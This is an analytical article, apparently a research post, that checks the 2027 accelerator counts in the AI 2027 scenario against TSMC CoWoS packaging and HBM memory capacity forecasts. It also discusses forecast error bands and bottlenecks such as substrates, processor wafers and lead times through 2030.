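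In June 2026 institutional investors again put the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at around 20% (TrendForce). If current projections for this year are right, capacity was close to 100,000 wafers per month, about ten times its level in August 2023. Demand must also have grown about tenfold for the gap to be so similar. Overbooking may have inflated both estimates of the gap, but it could not explain most of a tenfold increase.

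In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 wpm for TSMC at the end of 2026 and thought a shortage that year was relatively unlikely. If TSMC reaches 120,000–140,000 wpm and supply still falls 10% short of demand, as the investors expect, supply will have been 1.4 to 1.6 times the forecast and demand at least 1.5 to 1.8 times.

Forecasters can also overestimate demand. The high CoWoS forecasts of late 2024 may have come from taking customers' bookings at face value. Whether the next CoWoS forecasts are too low or too high therefore depends mainly on whether customers want more or less than TSMC's current plan assumes. For HBM, it also depends on which makers can produce memory that customers will accept.

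## Using capacity forecasts to check an AI scenario

AI scenarios often include how many accelerators companies will have by a certain year. Readers can use capacity forecasts to check whether manufacturers could package that many accelerators and supply them with memory in time. A scenario that passes this check can still be wrong about who will pay for the chips or what AI will be able to do with them.

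### The two limits

Packaging capacity limits how many accelerators the industry can finish in a year:

*accelerators = average wafers per month × 12 × packages per wafer × packaging yield*

Memory sets a separate limit:

*accelerators = total gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes per accelerator*

Every accelerator needs both CoWoS packaging and HBM, so the lower of the two capacity limits determines how many can be built. If there is packaging for 12 million accelerators but memory for only 9 million, the industry can finish 9 million. Epoch AI assumes that a failed package also destroys the memory inside, so a careful check also multiplies the memory limit by the packaging yield.

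### What the scenario requires

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated chip production for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research during 2027. The forecast has three figures for 2027 that are easy to confuse:

- **25 million:** the chips produced that year, if each were the size of an H100
- **60 million:** the computing power of those chips, in H100-equivalents
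- **100 million:** the world's total stock at the end of the year, in H100-equivalents

These figures are not package counts. Dean expected the leading accelerator of 2027 to be Nvidia's Rubin, with six times the performance of an H100. If all the new chips were Rubins, 60 million H100-equivalents would be 10 million accelerators.

Dean assumed that Rubin would have 2.4 times the die area of the H100, but HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA's Vera Rubin AI Superchip* describes two reticle-sized dies, which together have at most 2.1 times that area. At Dean's figure for performance per square millimetre, the scenario would need about 12 million Rubins.

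### The packaging limit for 2027

The number of packages per wafer is the least certain input. Round wafers waste space at the edge, and *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) lists this wasted space among the limits on today's large packages. A Rubin package is about 5.5 reticles in size, according to the website Live in the Future, or roughly 4,700 square millimetres. Only ten squares of that area, each 69 millimetres on a side, fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer, although dividing the wafer's area by the package's gives 15.

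Live in the Future puts the number of packages per wafer at "as few as 4", but that would leave nearly three-quarters of the wafer unused, so ten is more plausible. TSMC has said that yields for its 5.5-reticle packages consistently exceed 98%, according to TrendForce. With ten packages per wafer and a 98% yield, 10 million Rubins require an average of about 85,000 wafers per month (wpm).

The forecasts available in April 2025 did not include a figure for the end of 2027, so one has to be interpolated. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cited a newspaper's forecast of 90,000 wpm for the end of 2026, and SemiMedia had reported 150,000 for 2028–2029. A straight line from 90,000 at the end of 2026 to 150,000 at the end of 2028 gives 120,000 at the end of 2027.

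The newest forecast, from 18 November 2026, appears in *2027年晶圓、封裝還會旺？ 台股3檔一次看* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site SETN. It cites an investment institution's 2027 outlook that puts TSMC's capacity at 220,000 wpm by the end of that year. It is unclear whether this includes SoIC, TSMC's die-stacking method, but the figure is between the "at least 200,000" that Chen reported in July and the optimists' 240,000–260,000.

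| | Forecasts available in April 2025 | Forecasts from the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC capacity, end of 2026 | 90,000 wpm | 135,000 wpm |
| TSMC capacity, end of 2027 | 120,000 wpm | 220,000 wpm |
| Average during 2027 | 105,000 wpm | 177,500 wpm |
| Rubins that TSMC could package | 12.3 million | 20.9 million |
| Range with typical forecast errors | 7.9–19.3 million | 16.7–26.1 million |
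| Rubins the scenario needs | 10 million | 10 million |

The ranges are based on the median error of past CoWoS forecasts made at least a year ahead, which was a factor of 1.25 in either direction. Those forecasts were typically made about 16 months ahead. In April 2025, the end of 2027 was 32 months away, twice as long, so the older range applies the error twice, for a factor of 1.56. Applying it twice is a guess, because none of the forecasts scored so far were made more than 20 months ahead. Half of past errors were larger than the median, so the ranges don't cover the worst cases.

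In April 2025, the scenario could fairly be judged possible but not assured. TSMC could package 23% more Rubins than the 10 million required, but a typical forecast error could have erased that margin. With the higher requirement of 12 million, the margin was only about 3%.

The scenario clearly passes this check with the newer forecasts. Under the central estimate, it needs less than half of what TSMC could package. Even if that estimate is too high by as much as Citi's was for the end of 2025, TSMC could package about 15 million Rubins.

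Mistakes in the inputs could reverse either conclusion. Treating the 25 million H100-sized chips as packages would require an average of 213,000 wafers per month, more than the capacity in either forecast. Dividing the stock of 100 million, instead of the year's production, by six would give 16.7 million Rubins, which TSMC could make under the newer forecast but not the older one. At four packages per wafer, TSMC could make only 8.3 million packages even under the newer forecast.

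The timing of the expansion matters less, but it can still reduce the margin. Packaging starts about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, which lowers the newer limit for accelerators shipped in 2027 from 20.9 million to about 19 million. KGI also expected most of the year's expansion to come in the second half. If capacity stays at 135,000 wpm until July and then rises steadily to 220,000, TSMC can package only 18.4 million accelerators over the year, before adjusting for the eight weeks between packaging and shipping.

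TSMC doesn't package every accelerator, and not all of its CoWoS capacity goes to accelerators. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 86% of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. The four largest designers used about 87% of its CoWoS capacity in 2025. These two corrections nearly cancel out, so the table omits both.

Other processors could take more of the capacity than they did in 2025. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports a forecast that AMD's Venice server processor will need about 270,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, up from 50,000 in 2026. The 2027 figure is 13% of the capacity implied by the newer forecast. But TSMC serves accelerator customers first, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026), and server processors are moving to outside packagers such as ASE and Amkor.

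Two other estimates support the conclusion that the scenario clearly passes. Institutional investors cited by TrendForce expect TSMC's capacity to total about 2 million "units" in 2027. If those units are wafers, that is close to the 2.13 million used for the table. Digital Citizen reports that Nvidia could need around 1.2 million wafers. With ten Rubins per wafer, Nvidia alone would have nearly 12 million accelerators, more than the scenario requires from the whole industry.

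### The memory limit for 2027

Finding a total for HBM takes more steps, because TrendForce's public forecasts for 2027 give growth rates and shares instead of gigabytes. In April 2025, someone checking a scenario could have started with TrendForce's figure of 290 million GB for 2023 and applied its forecasts that demand would triple in 2024 and double in 2025. Growth of 60% a year after that, the SK Hynix projection that Dean cites, gives about 4.5 billion GB in 2027. That would be enough for about 15 million Rubins at 288 GB each, more than packaging capacity would have allowed.

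TrendForce's later figures put 2026 HBM shipments at roughly 3.4–3.75 billion GB, and it expects them to grow by 50–60% in 2027. That implies 5.1–6.0 billion GB in 2027, enough for 17–20 million Rubin GPUs after packaging losses. Memory now appears to limit production more than packaging capacity does, but the two limits are too close to be sure which is lower.

TrendForce's market shares allow a check on that growth rate. TrendForce expects HBM to supply 8%, 9% and 13% of DRAM bits at the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027. Averaging the start and end of each year gives 8.5% for 2026 and 11% for 2027. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* forecasts that total DRAM bits will grow by 24% in 2027, so HBM output should grow by a factor of:

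*1.24 × 11 ÷ 8.5 = 1.60*

This matches the top of the 50–60% range. Using only the year-end shares would give 79%, because they compare one December with the next.

The result also depends on how much memory each accelerator contains. Dean's table lists a Rubin Ultra with 768 GB for 2027. If the scenario's 10 million accelerators each held that much but were only as fast as a Rubin, they would need 7.7 billion GB, and the scenario would fail the check. But a chip with twice the memory would probably have more processor dies too, so the scenario would need fewer chips. It is therefore more useful to check memory per H100-equivalent, which is 48 GB for a Rubin with six times the H100's performance.

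Nvidia now seems to be planning a smaller Rubin Ultra. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report that it would have two processor dies instead of the rumoured four. TrendForce expects it to have 384 GB of memory. The memory forecast for 2027 would be enough for 13–15 million units of that size, so the scenario would still pass the check.

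The same method can test an analyst's forecast. DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. DRAMeXchange estimates that companies' own AI chips will have 216 or 288 GB of memory in 2026, and Nvidia's Rubin also has 288 GB. At those sizes, 26 million accelerators would need 5.6–7.5 billion GB of HBM. The forecast is feasible only if HBM output is near the top of the expected range or many of the accelerators have less memory.

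### Choosing an error band

Each capacity figure used to check a scenario needs the date it was forecast. In the packaging table, the newer forecast gives a limit 69% higher than the older one for the same year, chip and yield. Using the older forecast today would understate capacity, but judging the scenario's author by the newer one would rely on information that did not exist in April 2025.

The band should be wider for later dates, but it should not widen at a steady rate. Because packaging equipment takes about eight months to arrive, a fairly narrow band is reasonable until about the middle of 2027. The band should be wider for December 2027 and wider still for the end of 2028.

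Capacity can exceed even a recent forecast, because a forecast is not a physical limit. Suppose a scenario written in April 2025 had needed 16 million Rubins in 2027. The central forecast implied enough capacity for only 12.3 million, so a reader might have called the scenario impossible. The newer forecasts imply enough for 17–20 million. The forecast of 90,000 wpm for the end of 2026 described what people expected TSMC to build, and TSMC later decided to build more.

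Dean allowed for growth above TSMC's guidance of 60% a year, first assuming that raw packaging capacity would double each year, then reducing the rate to 65% because newer packages are harder to make. Starting from 37,500 wafers per month at the end of 2024, the two rates give 300,000 and 168,000 at the end of 2027. The newest forecast, 220,000, is between them. Adjusting the guidance upward has worked well so far, but a doubling every year would probably have been too much.

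It would be just as wrong to assume that forecasts are always too low. The 11 CoWoS forecasts for the end of 2024 had a median outcome ratio of 1.25. Suppose someone had multiplied the ten forecasts for the end of 2025 by 1.25 to correct for this:

| Forecasts for the end of 2025 | As published | Multiplied by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Median error if capacity was 70,000 wpm | Factor of 1.12 | Factor of 1.36 |
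| Median error if capacity was 80,000 wpm | Factor of 1.10 | Factor of 1.19 |

The correction increases the median error under either outcome, and if capacity was 70,000 wpm, it makes nine of the ten forecasts worse. It would probably have helped a year later, but nobody knew in advance which years would need it. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 wpm for the end of 2026. The correction raises that to 110,000 wpm, closer to the 130,000–140,000 wpm that analysts now expect.

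Applying TrendForce's 2.3-fold error from June 2023 to 220,000 wpm gives an implausible 506,000 wpm at the end of 2027. TSMC would have to nearly quadruple its capacity in a year. If capacity grew steadily, TSMC could package almost 38 million Rubins that year, which would need 11 billion GB of HBM, about twice the expected supply.

A sensible check starts from the published forecast and allows a range of error in both directions. The range can extend further above the forecast than below it when there is specific evidence of extra capacity, such as new equipment orders the forecast omits. If the scenario is infeasible only when capacity is near the bottom of that range, it is better described as "tight" than "impossible".

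### How the limiting input moves

A memory problem can change what a packaging line produces. In March 2026, KGI estimated that redesigning part of SK Hynix's HBM4 could delay shipments by about three months. KGI cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's 2026 CoWoS allocation from over half to less than half, but hardly changed its forecast of how much CoWoS capacity each customer would get.

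A check that counted only wafers would have missed the effect of Nvidia switching from Rubin to its older Blackwell chips. Ten Rubins on a wafer provide about 60 H100-equivalents by Dean's estimate. If 16 Blackwells fit on a wafer, each with 2.5 times the H100's performance, they provide 40. Each wafer that Nvidia switches then yields more accelerators but a third less computing power.

In August 2026, TSMC's Jun He warned that memory and ABF substrates were key bottlenecks, and TrendForce reported that he expected both to be in short supply for the next few years. ABF is an insulating film used to build up the layers of the substrate beneath the package. He also said of CoWoS, "We haven't fully met demand yet, but we're getting very close."

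Jun He runs TSMC's packaging business, so he had some reason to point to shortages elsewhere. Memory makers and analysts agreed that memory was short, but CoWoS remained a constraint too. Tom's Hardware still described it as one of the tightest links in the supply chain in October, and DIGITIMES reported in late November that TSMC's lines were full. Several inputs can be scarce at once, and expanding one may achieve little until the next one grows too.

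Neither formula includes substrates, so a scenario can pass both checks and still require more substrates than suppliers can make. Larger packages increase this risk because they need more substrate area. Anyone checking a scenario should list inputs without capacity figures as untested.

Processor wafers may need a check as well. Dean considered them very unlikely to limit AI chip production before the end of 2027. But Chen reported in September 2026 that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity was in short supply along with CoWoS. Epoch AI's formula for these wafers is:

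*wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)*

Roughly 60 reticle-sized dies fit on a wafer, and Epoch AI puts typical die yields at 50–85%. Ten million Rubins, with two dies each, would take 400,000–680,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 3-nanometre output was about 1.4 million wafers in 2025, so the scenario would use 28–48% of that. Twenty million Rubins would use 56–96%. Output is growing, and AI companies can outbid phone makers, but Apple alone probably used more of these wafers in 2025 than the four largest accelerator designers together. At twenty million Rubins, the supply of processor wafers could become the tightest limit on production.

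Prices can also change the limit on HBM supply, because memory makers can switch wafers to ordinary DRAM. The news site Bloomingbit reported in June that ordinary DRAM had become more expensive per gigabit than HBM. In August, TrendForce reported that talks between memory makers and customers over 2027 HBM supply had been stuck since the second quarter. Micron has since contracted most of its own supply, but a forecast for all three makers still depends on buyers paying enough to keep production lines on HBM.

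### Could growth slow after 2027?

Extending recent growth rates to 2030 would ignore reasons to expect a slowdown. In its newsletter, Epoch AI argues that growth in an AI company's computing power will slow because larger projects take longer. It estimates these lead times:

| Step | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of accelerators | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
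| Significantly upgrading a chip plant | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip plant | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They pay for one step, wait to see the return and then decide on the next. If each step takes longer, they see the return later and growth slows. Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. By its estimate, a company would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030.

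Memory already has some of these long lead times. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported a forecast that memory makers could meet only 60% of demand through 2027, with most new production lines reaching full operation in 2027 or 2028. Dean expected processor wafers to become the main limit after 2027 and to cut growth in chip production from 65% to about 25% a year. Production of 25 million H100-sized chips in 2027 would grow to 112 million in 2030 at 65% a year, or to 49 million at 25%.

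Skilled labour may also be scarce. KGI named trained staff as one of the limits on TSMC's expansion, although forecasts for 2027 kept rising afterwards. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people makes chip manufacturing unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. They conclude that this makes some near-term scenarios of transformative AI less likely, but that a large expansion is still plausible.

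That limit is far too high to affect a check for 2027. At Dean's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100 million H100s running at full speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. The limit is about 300,000 times that. The world's stock would have to grow about sixfold every year from the end of 2027 to reach it by 2034, compared with 2.25-fold growth in Dean's forecast. The limit can rule out only scenarios with explosive growth in chip production.

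The main reply to the lead-time argument is that people can shorten lead times or avoid waiting. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and better measures of AI's economic value could let investors commit before they see revenue. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but thinks the effect could be about half its estimate.

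So far, packaging has not fitted the slowdown argument well. If TSMC ends 2026 at 135,000 wafers per month, its capacity will have grown about ninefold in three years, while equipment lead times rose only from 3–6 months to about 8. Part of the reason, according to TrendForce, is that CoWoS does not need the $150 million-plus lithography machines that a leading-edge processor plant needs. TSMC can also send work to outside packagers. Square panels, which waste less space, could replace round wafers, but Live in the Future forecasts no volume production before 2028–2029.

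Long lead times are more likely to delay new capacity for memory and processor wafers than for packaging, so a CoWoS forecast alone would probably overestimate how many AI chips could be made in a scenario set in 2030.
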